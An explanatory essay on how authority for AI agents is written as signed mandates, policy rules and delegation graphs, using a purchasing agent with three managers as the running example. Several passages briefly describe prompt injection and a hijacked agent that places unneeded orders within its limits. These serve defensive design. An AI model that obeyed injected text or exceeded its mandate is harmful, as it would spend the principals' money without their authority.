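# Formal Mandates for AI Agents: How Authority Is Written Down and How Conflicts Are Found and Settled

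## What a mandate is, and an example with three principals

A mandate is a revocable record of what an agent may do, and sometimes must do, on behalf of a principal, who can be a person, an organisation or a role such as finance director. Lawyers have worked with mandates for more than two centuries, mostly so that one person can buy, sell or sign for another. Engineers now write them for AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that choose their own steps towards a goal.

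An agent needs a written mandate because it chooses its own steps. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts an agent with an ordinary process, which executes a prewritten program. An agent that keeps a factory supplied decides at run time whom to contact, what to order and when, so nobody can tell from its code what it will do. Anyone who wants to limit its actions has to write the limits down separately.

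### What goes into a mandate

A grant is an entry that permits a kind of action within stated limits, such as ordering office supplies for up to €200. A duty requires the agent to do something. In deontic logic, the logic of what one must and may do, the term for this is "obligation". A prohibition forbids an action, no matter who else permits it. The scope of a mandate is the set of actions, objects, amounts and times it covers.

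Most designs for AI agents deny by default, so an agent may not do anything that no grant covers. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a proxy that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against signed mandates. The proxy refuses the call if the mandate is missing or expired, the signature fails to verify, or the tool is unknown. In *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, a vendor's proposal for a similar record, Kroehl (2026) writes that "silence in a mandate is not a route to authorization", so an action that no grant addresses may not even be queued for approval.

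Prohibitions matter when an agent has more than one principal. If the first principal has neither granted nor prohibited an action, a second can grant it, but the second cannot lift a prohibition the first has made. With only one principal, prohibitions are nearly superfluous, because the agent already refuses anything without a grant.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper, Ferreira (2026) counts a record as a mandate only if the principal creates it by an act of authorisation and can revoke it, and the agent's behaviour on the principal's behalf originates in it. A thermostat's setpoint barely qualifies, since the person who sets it gives the device its task and can change or clear the setpoint at will. A software preference that only adjusts a service already running for other reasons does not qualify.

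The agent also has to turn the record into something it can act on. Ferreira writes this step as J → (I, φ, ρ), where the mandate J becomes a set of intentions I, a policy φ that determines what the agent may do, and a profile ρ that weights what matters. "Take care of my travel" might become an intention to watch for trips and book them, a spending cap with a ban on unconfirmed bookings, and a heavy weight on punctuality. Most of that is absent from the sentence itself, so a delegation can go wrong before the agent acts.

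### Where the idea comes from

"Mandate" is a term from civil law, the family of legal systems based on codes. Article 1984 of the French Civil Code of 1804, which Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024) reproduces in the original, defines a mandate as an act by which one person gives another the power to do something for him and in his name. The contract forms only when the agent accepts. Under Article 2130 of the Civil Code of Québec, an agent who accepts binds himself to exercise the power, so a civil-law mandate carries a duty as well as a permission. OACIQ's *Protected adults*, a guide for the province's real-estate brokers, quotes the article.

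Common-law countries reach similar results through agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, in which the agent owes the principal loyalty. The relationship arises when one person shows that he wants another to act for him and under his control, and the other agrees. A paper presented on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that agency is a subject of its own within the common law, and that contract is not its core.

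Racioppi explicitly models the software record on the Italian contract of mandate (Articles 1703 to 1741 of the Civil Code), so that lawyers and auditors will already know what scope, delegation and revocation mean. But only the principal signs Racioppi's record, and it has no equivalent of the acceptance that creates a human agent's duty to perform. The record lists only permissions, limits and prohibitions, so an agent that did nothing would comply with it. Anyone who wants an AI agent to have a duty to act has to write that duty into the record.

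Law and software also differ in how they treat actions the mandate doesn't mention. Under the French code, as given in French Business Law's *Article 1989 of the French Civil Code*, the agent can do nothing beyond the mandate, but lawyers read mandates generously. Kleinschmidt's *Authority of Agents* (2012) reports that the main European and international model rules imply authority for all incidental acts needed for the mandate's purpose. McGill University's private-law dictionary notes that in Québec the agent's powers extend to whatever can be inferred from the powers conferred. On that approach, a human buyer with authority to purchase a machine can usually also book a lorry to transport it. Software under deny-by-default can't book the lorry until somebody writes a grant for it, which makes the rule predictable but the mandate longer.

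It is an open question whether a court would treat a signed machine-readable mandate as a legal act of delegation. The Restatement defines an agent as a person who consents, and software does not obviously consent. Racioppi concedes that this reading is not settled doctrine.

### Instructions, capabilities and ownership

People often run a mandate together with three other things.

An instruction calls for action now, whereas a mandate fixes in advance what the agent may do when instructions arrive. In Ferreira's account, a message counts as an instruction only if it comes from an authenticated source with authority over the agent and tells the agent to act at once. Even a message that meets these conditions cannot authorise anything outside the mandate's scope, however clearly it is worded. The principal can widen the mandate only by amending it through the same kind of act of authorisation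 that created it.

The rules for human agents are looser than this. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed that the principal wants the act done. A phone call can be enough. There is good reason to be stricter with language models. Foster points out that an agent interprets a web page or an email with the same machinery it uses to interpret its principal's orders, so an attacker can plant text that works as a command (prompt injection). If any instruction could enlarge a mandate, a convincing forgery could too.

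Technical capability is also distinct from authority. A company may give its agent a bank login that works for any payee and any sum, but the login does not determine which payments the agent is authorized to make. Foster defines an agent by its goal, its generator of courses of action, its memory and its interface to the environment, and deliberately leaves authority out. Authority belongs to the relationship between agent and principal, so inspecting the software alone will not reveal it.

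Lawyers similarly distinguish what the principal allows the agent to do (*quod licet*) from what the agent has the legal power to do in dealings with outsiders (*quod potest*). Kleinschmidt observes that the English word "agency" covers both. The difference can cost a principal money. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a buyer who exceeds his mandate may still bind his company if the seller reasonably believed that he had authority and that belief traces back to something the company conveyed. A limit that the seller never sees therefore does not fully protect the company.

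Ownership, finally, is the power to keep the system running or shut it down. In Ferreira's example, a vendor operates an agent and a customer holds its mandate. The vendor can switch the agent off, while the customer can revoke the mandate, which ends the agent's authority to act for that customer but leaves the software running. Neither power includes the other. Likewise, a company's IT department does not gain a say over purchasing by hosting the purchasing agent.

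### Why the question became practical

Much of this can stay unwritten for a human employee, who can ask questions. AI agents act faster than anyone can answer their questions, and often long after anyone last checked on them. In 2026 several engineers brought the problem to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

Yossif (2026), in *Problem Statement*, separates two moments. At T0, a human authorises an agent, for example to place orders within stated limits. At T1, which may be hours or days later, the agent places an order while the human is absent by design. The agent's valid credentials show that somebody gave it authority in the past, but not that this order, to this supplier and for this amount, is within the constraints the human signed. Yossif describes this as the gap between an authorised agent and an authorised action.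 Security engineers call the general pattern the confused deputy, in which a program uses someone's authority for actions that person never approved.

A person can sensibly set limits on only a handful of actions in one sitting, while an agent can execute thousands. The faster the agent works, the larger the share of its actions that no person has considered individually. Requiring approval for every action would solve this but defeat the purpose of having an agent.

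Existing tools do part of what a mandate does. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for letting one program use another service on a user's behalf, issues tokens for classes of operation, so a token for placing orders doesn't distinguish a €50 order to a regular supplier from a €50,000 order to a stranger. Audit logs record individual actions, but only afterwards, and the system that acted writes them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol comes closest, because it carries a person's signed limits through to the payment. However, it can only describe amounts, payees and payment instruments, not a data export or a configuration change.

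Yossif sets out requirements for a mechanism but does not propose one. A solution must bind the details of each action cryptographically to the signed constraints, and anyone other than the agent must be able to check the result and get the same verdict every time. It must also fail closed, meaning that an action counts as outside the mandate unless someone can positively verify that it is within it. Yossif divides constraints into hard ones, which the agent may never cross, and escalating ones, where crossing the line sends the decision back to the principal. If the escalation line is badly chosen, the human may be consulted almost never or about everything.

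The document is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted, and it argues from the structure of the problem without reporting how often agents overstep. Other drafts raise related problems. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human‑Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, objects that identity systems authenticate software without tying it to the human who authorised it. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, objects that agents cross company boundaries, which existing authorisation methods were not designed for. Kroehl adds that Singapore's regulator, in a framework of May 2026, recommends authorisations that are limited in scope and time and never exceed the permissions of the human who gives them. Kroehl has a product to promote, but the diagnosis follows from how credentials work and does not depend on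 incident statistics.

The draft says little about principals who change their minds or agents with more than one principal. It tests an action at T1 against constraints from T0, although the principal may have changed his mind in between. Yossif lists this as a security risk but does not take it further. The draft also defines the principal as a single natural person, whereas companies usually have several managers giving the same agent orders, on different dates and for different reasons. The law of agency has long allowed human co-principals to do this.

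### A purchasing agent with three principals

Take a manufacturer that uses an AI agent to buy parts. Three people in the company have given it mandates.

| Principal | Date | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | 5 January | All orders for parts go to supplier S or supplier T only, at most €8,000 an order and €20,000 a calendar month, Monday to Friday. |
| Operations manager | 1 March | Whenever stock of a certain part falls below 100 units, order 150 units at €50 each (€7,500) within 24 hours. |
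| Compliance officer | 15 March | Buy nothing from S until it is audited. |

Only S and a third supplier, U, sell the part that the operations manager has in mind.

The finance director's mandate contains a grant to order parts from S or T within the limits. The words "all" and "only" add a prohibition, since they apply to every order for parts, including orders that somebody else wants. Suppose it is February and the agent holds no other mandate. It may order €6,000 of bearings from T on a Wednesday. It may not order them on a Saturday, and if it has already spent €15,000 that month, it may not order them at all, because the total would reach €21,000. It may not hire a forklift either, because that is not an order for parts and no grant covers it. Another manager with the power to grant permission for the forklift could do so, but no other manager's grant would allow the agent to buy bearings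 from U, because the finance director has prohibited it.

The operations manager's mandate is a duty with a trigger, a quantity, a price and a deadline, but it names no supplier. The compliance officer's mandate is a prohibition that lasts until the audit and has no fixed end date.

All three principals hold roles, but definitions differ on whether a role can itself be a principal. Racioppi and Ferreira allow it, while Yossif's definition requires a natural person. If the finance director resigns, a mandate that belongs to the role stays in force and the successor can revoke it. If the mandate belongs to the individual, someone has to decide what happens to the limits the director set.

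Each mandate is reasonable on its own. Spending caps and a short list of suppliers limit the damage from a mistake or fraud, and weekday ordering means that someone is in the office when the agent spends money. An automatic reorder makes sense because a factory that runs out of a part may have to stop the line, and at €7,500 the order is within the finance director's limit for a single order. Suspending purchases from a supplier until an audit is an ordinary precaution. None of the three managers mentions the other two.

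## Mandates as signed tuples

The plainest formal mandate is a tuple, which is a list of fields in a fixed order. Racioppi uses eight fields, M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ_P), and the last is the principal's signature over the other seven. The finance director's mandate fits into them roughly like this:

| Field | What it holds | Finance director's mandate |
|---|---|---|
| id | A globally unique identifier | FD-February |
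| P | The principal, tied to a verifiable identity such as an electronic certificate | The role of finance director |
| A | The agent: its key pair, a fingerprint of the deployed software, and the model and version | The purchasing agent |
| Σ | The scope, a finite set of grants | One grant, g₁ below |
| Γ | Conditions on the circumstances of a call | Monday to Friday |
| V | The period of validity | 1 to 28 February |
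| D | Whether the agent may issue sub-mandates to other agents | No |
| σ_P | The signature | The finance director's |

The agent field includes the model's version, so a company that switches to a newer model would presumably need a new signature.

Each grant is a smaller tuple, g = (τ, Π, κ, q). The tool τ is a function that the agent can call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside software. Π is a set of constraints on the arguments of the call. The oversight class κ is "auto" if a matching call may run at once, "confirm" if a person has to approve it, and "forbid" if the proxy should refuse it but keep it visible in the log. The quota q caps a rate or a running total. The director needs one grant:

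g₁ = (order_parts, {supplier ∈ {S, T}, total ≤ €8,000}, auto, €20,000 in total)

Two of the director's limits, the monthly cap and the weekday rule, are not straightforward to express in the tuple. Racioppi's example of a running total covers the whole validity period, so the simplest way to get a monthly cap is to sign a new mandate every month. The weekday rule is harder because the conditions Racioppi lists for Γ are time-of-day windows, the deployment, the session and a declared purpose, not days of the week. A validity period from Monday to Friday would exclude weekends, but the €20,000 cap would then reset every week. The table therefore assumes that someone has added a weekday condition.

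### Why the constraint language is small

A constraint in Π tests one argument of the call. It can check that the argument equals a value, belongs to a list, lies in a numeric range, starts with a given prefix (for validated identifiers only), or is present or absent. Racioppi allows only these checks because the authorisation decision "must not itself become an unauditable program". The constraint language cannot express general programs, so every check finishes in constant time and an auditor can explain each one in a line. No language model takes part in the decision, so an attacker who has persuaded the agent to make a call cannot use the same persuasion on the proxy.

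The drawback is that some ordinary rules cannot be written in the language. It has no multiplication, so if the ordering tool took a quantity and a unit price but no total, the director could not write the €8,000 limit. It has no negation, so "any supplier except S" has to be written as a list of all the other suppliers. It also cannot look up whether S has passed its audit. A developer could add an argument for that to the tool, but this would be a weak safeguard because the agent would fill it in itself.

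The same problem affects other systems. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe that the available predicates and observations determine which requirements a rule-based check can express, and that one agent action can affect several tools and services. A check on arguments covers only what the agent sends, so a €7,900 order passes even if S adds €300 for delivery.

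Racioppi plans to measure what share of pilot customers' needs the language can express and how much delay the proxy adds. The target is for 95% of automatic decisions to add no more than 5% to a tool's median running time. The system is still under construction, and the paper reports no results.

### From mandate to decision

The proxy intercepts each call and looks for an admissible grant. A grant is admissible if the signatures verify, the call falls within V and Γ, the tool matches, every constraint in Π holds and the quota is not exhausted. The decision function δ then returns one of three verdicts:

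- PERMIT, if some admissible grant has the class "auto"
- ESCALATE, if some admissible grant has the class "confirm"
- DENY otherwise

Here are three calls under the finance director's mandate, with no other mandate in force.

| Call | Checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| €7,500 to S on a Tuesday, first order of the month | Supplier, amount and day all pass; running total €7,500 | PERMIT |
| The same order on a Saturday | The day fails, so no grant is admissible | DENY |
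| A third €7,500 order in the month, on a weekday | Running total would be €22,500, over €20,000 | DENY |

The third verdict depends on reading the quota as the director obviously means it, as a limit on the total including the new order. After two orders the agent has spent €15,000, so the quota is literally "not exhausted", and a programmer who checked only that would let the third order through. The implementation has to add the new order to the total before comparing it with the quota.

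On the Saturday the proxy refuses without asking anyone. If the director prefers to be asked, a grant for Saturdays with the class "confirm" would have to go in a separate mandate, because Γ applies to the whole mandate. The director could also ratify the refused call on Monday by signing an approval, which is added to the log alongside the refusal.

Suppose the director adds a grant with the class "confirm" for orders to T between €8,001 and €12,000. When the agent tries to place a €10,000 order, the proxy holds the call and escalates it to a person. It shows the order next to the clause that stopped it, so that the person can judge the order against the authority behind it. Each grant has its own quota, so spending under the new grant doesn't count towards the €20,000 unless the implementation shares one counter between the grants.

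### A duty has nowhere to go

Now try the operations manager's mandate. The closest grant is this one:

g₂ = (order_parts, {item = the part, quantity = 150, unit price = €50}, auto, none)

The mandate allows the agent to order 150 units at €50 each but does not require it to. The listed conditions have no place for the trigger, stock below 100 units, or for the 24-hour deadline. The manager could let the mandate expire after a day, but the agent would then only lose the option to order, whereas an agent that misses a deadline has failed to do its job.

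Adding more fields would not be enough, because the proxy evaluates δ only when it intercepts a call. If stock falls to 80 and the agent does nothing, no call arrives and the log stays empty. The log would show no violation, even if the production line stopped a week later. To catch the failure, another program would have to track the stock level and the time, and check whether the required order had gone out. A trigger, an action and a deadline are easy to write down, but monitoring them requires checking a period of time instead of a single call.

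### A contradiction inside one mandate

The decision function has a flaw that does not depend on duties. Suppose the director hears about the compliance officer's concerns and adds a ban on S:

g₃ = (order_parts, {supplier = S}, forbid, none)

The director forgets to take S off the list in g₁. On Tuesday the agent tries to order €7,500 of parts from S, and the call satisfies both grants. PERMIT requires only one admissible "auto" grant, and g₁ is one, so the order goes through.

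"Forbid" never appears in the published function. If a call matches only a "forbid" grant, the verdict is DENY, but it would also be DENY without the grant. So a "forbid" grant cannot change any verdict. This contradicts Racioppi's description of the class, which says the proxy denies matching calls outright.

The "confirm" class has a milder version of the problem. Suppose the director adds a "confirm" grant for orders above €5,000 and leaves g₁ unchanged. An order for €7,500 then meets the conditions for both PERMIT and ESCALATE. The proxy reads the cases from top to bottom, so it permits the order without asking the director. Under the published function, adding a grant can only widen what the agent may do, so the director has to edit or delete an existing grant to narrow it.

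This looks like a slip in the formula, since the prose is clear and Racioppi's rules for sub-mandates already treat "confirm" as stricter than "auto". Testing the classes in the opposite order fixes it: the proxy denies a call if any matching grant forbids it, otherwise escalates if one requires confirmation, otherwise permits the call if one is automatic, and denies it if nothing matches. A developer who built the proxy from the original formula would get the permissive version. Even the corrected function settles the contradiction without notifying the director that g₁ and g₃ conflict.

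### The IETF envelope draft

Kroehl's proposal for an authorisation envelope is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no standing as a standard. The envelope has three blocks, which list the permitted actions, set constraints and fix the period of validity. In the September 2026 revision, an issuer may add grants marked "allow", "hold" or "forbid", and a matching "forbid" overrides any "allow".

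The draft, however, matches a "forbid" grant on the type of action alone and tells the verifier not to evaluate the grant's constraints. The action type may not include recipients or amounts. So a grant that forbids ordering parts, with a constraint limiting the ban to supplier S, would also block orders to supplier T. To ban S alone, the issuer has to remove S from the "allow" grant or treat buying from S as a separate kind of action with its own name.

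When an "allow" grant and a "hold" grant both match, the one that comes first in the text applies. The verifier goes through the grants from top to bottom and stops at the first whose constraints are all met. If the director allows orders up to €8,000 and, further down, holds orders above €5,000, the €7,500 order goes through. If the two lines were swapped, it would wait for approval. This dependence on position is a familiar hazard in long lists of firewall rules.

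Kroehl's constraint language is even smaller than Racioppi's. It has exact matches, lists and whole-number ranges, and it keeps no memory of earlier calls, so that two independent verifiers with the same mandate and transaction reach the same verdict, byte for byte. A running total would break that, since the verdict would also depend on what the agent had already spent. Kroehl openly accepts that an agent with a limit of 1,000 per transfer can get permission for 1,000 again and again. In the example, the grants would permit the third €7,500 order.

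The envelope's separate constraints block can limit the number of actions in a period. A limit of two orders a month would cap monthly spending at €16,000, but it would also block a third order for €500. The block is extensible, so an issuer could define a monthly budget there, provided the verifier can track spending against it.

Kroehl publishes 26 test cases and reports that a separately written implementation reproduced every expected result, including one in which a "forbid" grant outranks an "allow". This is more evidence than Racioppi offers. The results are evidence that two programs can apply the rules in the same way, which matters for a standard, but they do not show whether the rules can express the limits a company's managers want.

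### Subject, action, resource, condition

Access-control engineers were writing rules of this kind long before AI agents existed. XACML, a standard whose third version OASIS published in 2013, describes a request by its subject (who is asking), action, resource (what the action affects) and environment. A rule specifies which requests it applies to, any further condition, and whether to permit or deny them. Racioppi borrows one idea directly from XACML, which is to have one component make the decision and another enforce it.

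Cedar, a policy language that Amazon Web Services released as open source in 2023, is easier to read. The compliance officer's ban would look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing",
  action == Action::"orderParts",
  resource == Supplier::"S"
) unless { resource.audited };
```

Unlike Racioppi's version, this one can apply the ban to S alone and lift it when the audit is done, as long as the application supplies the supplier's audit status. In Cedar, a matching "forbid" overrides every "permit". XACML lets the policy's author choose among several combining rules. Both languages have tools that search policies for contradictions.

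XACML also distinguishes "deny" from "not applicable", which it returns when no rule covers the request. Racioppi's function returns DENY in both cases. The difference matters once there are two principals. Suppose the compliance officer signs a mandate that contains only the ban on S, and the agent wants to order €3,000 of bearings from T. The finance director's mandate gives PERMIT, but the compliance officer's gives DENY because it contains no grants. If the proxy required every mandate to permit a call, the compliance officer's mandate would block the order from T, even though it bans only S. If one permission were enough, the finance director's mandate would let orders to S through despite the ban. No rule based only on these verdicts can distinguish a principal's objection from a mandate that doesn't cover the request.

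Racioppi doesn't offer such a rule. The decision function takes a single mandate, or a single chain of sub-mandates, and the model explicitly covers only one authority. Racioppi leaves mandates from different organisations, with their conflicting quotas and separate revocations, to future work. Within one company, somebody could merge the three managers' wishes into one mandate before signing it, but they would have to find and settle the conflicts by hand.

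Rules in XACML and Cedar mostly lack a stated author. In Cedar, the "principal" is whoever makes the request, here the agent, and no field that affects the decision records which manager wrote the rule. XACML 3.0 can name the issuer of a policy, but in an ordinary installation an administrator loads the rules into a central store, and the system treats them as valid because they are there. This works well inside one company's network, but an outside supplier cannot check the rules, and a manager who wants to withdraw one has to go through the administrator.

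In XACML, an "obligation" is an instruction that the enforcing component must carry out along with a decision, such as sending an email whenever it permits a payment. It is not a duty in the sense used here, because it arises only when someone makes a request. So XACML can't express the operations manager's reorder rule either.

### Payment mandates in AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, by contrast, exists to convince outsiders. Google announced it in September 2025. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google donated it the following April to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Version 0.2, released alongside the donation, added payments made while the user is away, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. Older descriptions, such as IBM's *AI gets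 a wallet*, use the names "intent" and "cart" mandates, which the current specification has replaced.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* now defines two types of mandate. A checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy specific items. A payment mandate proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the same merchant-signed checkout, so the agent cannot use approval for one basket to pay for another.

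Each type can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises one specific transaction. An open mandate contains constraints that a later transaction must meet, along with the public key of the agent that may use it. If the user is present, she looks at the finished basket and signs the closed mandates directly. If she will be away, she signs open mandates in advance. The agent later finds a suitable basket, signs the closed mandates with its own key, and hands over both the open and closed mandates. The merchant and the payment companies then check the closed mandates against the constraints she signed.

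The user consents on what the protocol calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on deterministic code with no language model involved. The agent itself drafts the mandate, as AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes, and could make it too broad if it has misunderstood the task or been manipulated by a prompt injection. The trusted surface ensures that the user is shown the real text before signing it, but not that she reads it.

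AP2's *Payment Mandate* can express most of the finance director's limits as constraints. The director can list S and T as the allowed payees, cap each payment and set a budget for repeated use. The budget rule avoids Racioppi's ambiguity by adding the requested amount to what the agent has already spent and comparing the sum with the maximum. The third order therefore fails. The budget covers the life of the mandate, so the director would again need a separate mandate for each month.

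The specification defines the cap per payment in whole cents, but its example on the same page gives 100.50. A director who typed 8000, meaning €8,000, would set a limit of €80.

There is no constraint for weekdays. Anyone may define a new constraint, but a verifier must treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed. The agent can then ask the user for direct approval, whereas Racioppi's model refuses the action. There are no prohibitions, and all constraints must hold at once, so adding a constraint can only narrow what the agent may do. Two contradictory constraints stop the purchase, but a contradiction would allow it under Racioppi's grants as published.

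AP2 can also describe the operations manager's order in detail. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines a constraint that fixes the items and their quantities, so she could sign for exactly 150 units of the part. The agent could not buy 100 from S and 50 from U, because the evaluation rule does not let one open mandate cover several checkouts. But her mandate would only permit the purchase, not require it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100", which sounds like a conditional order. If the price drops and the agent does nothing, no merchant receives a mandate to check, so nobody notices.

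The seller has to check a mandate's limits, which is an advantage over a company's internal controls. A merchant that has just verified a mandate for €8,000 would find it hard to argue apparent authority on the ground that it believed the agent could spend €50,000. The agent also reveals only the constraints relevant to the purchase, so S need not learn that T is on the list.

### What a signature proves

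A valid signature shows that someone with the principal's key approved these exact fields and that nobody has changed them since. If the finance director later regrets an order that S delivered in good faith, the signed mandate makes it hard for the director to deny authorising it.

How much a signature proves depends on whose key made it. In one of AP2's two arrangements, the agent's provider signs on the user's behalf after she consents on the provider's trusted surface. The merchant then relies on the provider's assurance that she agreed, which is reliable only if the provider keeps the agent away from the key. No signature can show that the company gave the finance director power over purchasing.

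It also doesn't make the mandate wise. Racioppi concedes that constraints limit authority but leave judgment to the principal. An attacker who took over the purchasing agent could place two €8,000 orders and one €4,000 order every month, all with S or T and on weekdays, for parts the factory doesn't need, and every order would pass. Racioppi therefore recommends narrow scopes and quotas, which at least set a known limit on the loss.

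A signature also does not make one mandate consistent with another. The finance director, the operations manager and the compliance officer can each sign a valid mandate, and every signature will verify even if the agent cannot obey all three mandates. In AP2 the conflict may never be noticed, because the agent chooses which mandate to present, and a merchant that sees the finance director's permission cannot know about the compliance officer's ban. Racioppi's proxy keeps the mandates in one store and could compare them before the agent acts, but the published decision function does not do this.

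## Mandates as delegation graphs

An agent with a mandate often delegates part of the work. The purchasing agent might hand all orders for bearings to an agent that specialises in them, and that agent might use another to compare prices. A delegation graph records who has given authority to whom. Its nodes are the parties (people, agents and sometimes tools). Each edge represents one act of delegation. It points from the giver to the receiver and specifies the authority given. A node whose authority comes from no other node, such as the finance director, is a root.

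Most authorisation software does not record the full chain of delegations. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, observes that existing engines keep only one member of the chain, usually the most recent caller. When the bearings agent sends an order, the ordering system receives only that agent's identity, so it cannot check whether the agent's authority goes back to the finance director.

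The finance director's mandate in the last section did not allow sub-mandates. Suppose from here on that it does.

### Reducing a chain to one mandate

Engineers worked out the basic calculation in the 1990s for SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), a design for certificates that give permissions to cryptographic keys. Ellison (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, treats a certificate as five fields: the issuer I, the subject S who receives the authority, a yes-or-no field D for whether the subject may delegate further, the authorisation A, and the validity dates V. Two certificates in a chain reduce to one:

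⟨I₁, S₁, D₁, A₁, V₁⟩ + ⟨I₂, S₂, D₂, A₂, V₂⟩ → ⟨I₁, S₂, D₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, V₁ ∩ V₂⟩

The rule applies only if the subject of the first certificate is the issuer of the second (S₁ = I₂), the first certificate allows delegation (D₁ = TRUE), and neither intersection is empty. Here it is with the finance director's mandate for February, leaving out the monthly cap and the weekday rule:

| Field | Director's certificate | Purchasing agent's certificate | Result |
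|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Finance director | Purchasing agent | Finance director |
| Subject | Purchasing agent | Bearings agent | Bearings agent |
| Delegation | TRUE | FALSE | FALSE |
| Authorisation | Order parts from S or T, up to €8,000 an order | Order parts from T or U, up to €10,000 an order | Order parts from T, up to €8,000 an order |
| Validity | 1 to 28 February | 15 February to 15 March | 15 to 28 February |

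The validity period runs from the later of the two start dates to the earlier of the two end dates. If the purchasing agent's certificate had started on 1 March, the periods would not overlap and the bearings agent would have no authority. A longer chain reduces the same way, one pair at a time. The agent that wants to act supplies its certificates in order, so the verifier doesn't have to search for a path.

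The purchasing agent tried to delegate two permissions it did not have, ordering from U and spending €10,000 on an order, and the intersection removes both. Tallam applies the same principle to AI agents by defining an agent's effective authority as the intersection of the unexpired permissions along its whole chain. The drawback is that no one is notified of the excess. If the bearings agent reads only its own certificate, it will treat buying from U as permitted until a verifier refuses the order.

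### Attenuation and its gaps

Attenuation is the requirement that delegated authority never exceed the authority it came from. Let H(i) be the set of actions that party i may take or pass on, and G(i, j) the set that i grants to j. If j has no other source of authority, attenuation requires for every edge that

H(j) ⊆ G(i, j) ⊆ H(i)

These inclusions mean that nobody at the bottom of a chain can do anything the root could not. In practice, this condition is harder to enforce than it looks.

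First, it compares sets of actions, but software has only the text of the two mandates. Suppose the director's grant has two constraints, "supplier is S or T" and "total at most €8,000", and the purchasing agent passes on only the supplier constraint. The agent's list of constraints is a subset of the director's, but it grants more because it has no price limit. A grant with the constraints "supplier is T" and "total at most €5,000" has no constraint in common with the director's, although it is narrower on both supplier and price. A program that compared the constraints literally would get both cases wrong.

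A correct check requires a definition of "narrower" for each field. This is easy to define for numbers and lists, but it is harder to say whether "order parts" includes negotiating a two-year supply contract. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, conclude that attenuation requires an ordering of scopes by meaning, that these orderings differ by domain, and that the policy designer must supply them.

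SPKI builds an ordering into its format. An authorisation is a list, and by convention each added entry narrows it, so a list that names a server and a directory grants less than one that names only the server. Ellison's intersection of the two is the longer list. This works only if every new entry that developers invent also narrows the authorisation. Suppose a developer adds "express" to the end of a list to mean that the agent may pay for express delivery. Intersecting the director's shorter list with the purchasing agent's longer one keeps "express", and the bearings agent gains a permission that the director never meant to give.

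Budgets cause a different problem. The director lets the purchasing agent spend €20,000 a month. The purchasing agent delegates to a bearings agent and a motors agent, each with a limit of €20,000 a month. Neither limit exceeds the parent's, so a check on each edge passes, but together the two agents can spend €40,000. SPKI's reduction would not detect this either, because it works on one chain at a time and both chains reduce to a valid limit of €20,000. The problem arises because attenuation compares single actions, and each €7,500 order is acceptable by itself, while a budget limits all the orders together.

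So budgets have to be summed across sub-agents. If Bᵢ is the budget of party i, sᵢ the amount that i spends itself and b(i, j) the amount it passes to j, the condition is

sᵢ + Σⱼ b(i, j) ≤ Bᵢ

The purchasing agent could give each sub-agent €10,000 and spend nothing itself. Each sub-agent can then track its own spending without contacting the other, but one may have too little for an order while the other has money left. If the bearings agent needs two orders of €6,000 and the motors agent needs one of €5,000, the second bearings order fails even though the three orders total only €17,000. A shared counter would allow that order, but every order would then depend on the counter, which has to reserve the money before the order goes out. Otherwise both agents could read that the company has spent €12,000, each place an order for €7,500, and bring the total to €27,000.

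The remaining gap is that Ferreira's containment formula does not limit what a delegator may grant. It bounds what each delegate may do by what its delegator granted, which is only the left half of the condition above, H(j) ⊆ G(i, j). If the purchasing agent, with its limit of €8,000, grants the bearings agent €12,000, and the bearings agent stays within €12,000, the formula holds even though the grant exceeds the purchasing agent's own authority. Ferreira clearly intends to rule this out and writes that authority cannot grow along a chain.

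Ferreira's next formula partly closes the gap by intersecting the non-negotiable boundaries of every party that binds the agent, including the delegating agents along the chain. This stops a €12,000 order if the director's cap counts as such a boundary. It may not stop an action that nobody prohibited and nobody granted, such as hiring a forklift. The purchasing agent has no authority to hire one and should not be able to create that authority by delegating it, so an implementation would have to treat the absence of a grant as a boundary too. The simplest repair is to add the missing condition, G(i, j) ⊆ H(i), and check it when the purchasing agent signs the delegation. The check then alerts the purchasing agent immediately if it has granted too much.

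### Taking authority back

Revocation is simple in a chain. If the director withdraws the purchasing agent's mandate, every agent below it also loses its authority. But a graph can have several routes to the same agent, and then somebody has to work out which agents lose which authority.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give an exact answer for the case where any one source of authority is enough. Let reach(G) be the set of parties that can be reached from a root by following edges in the graph G. When a principal or an agent withdraws the edge e, the parties that lose authority are

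reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

In words, these are the parties reachable before the withdrawal and not after it.

In an example with four parties, the finance director F delegates the ordering of parts to the purchasing agent P and to a maintenance agent M, and both delegate it to the bearings agent B. The edges F→P, F→M, P→B and M→B form a diamond. Before any withdrawal, reach(G) = {F, P, M, B}.

Suppose first that one parent is enough. If P withdraws its delegation to B, all four parties are still reachable, because the route F→M→B remains. The difference is the empty set, so nobody loses authority. If the director withdraws F→P instead, the reachable set shrinks to {F, M, B} and only P loses all authority. B keeps only the authority that came through M. If M had delegated orders up to €500, B could no longer place an order for €5,000, so the calculation has to be run separately for each permission.

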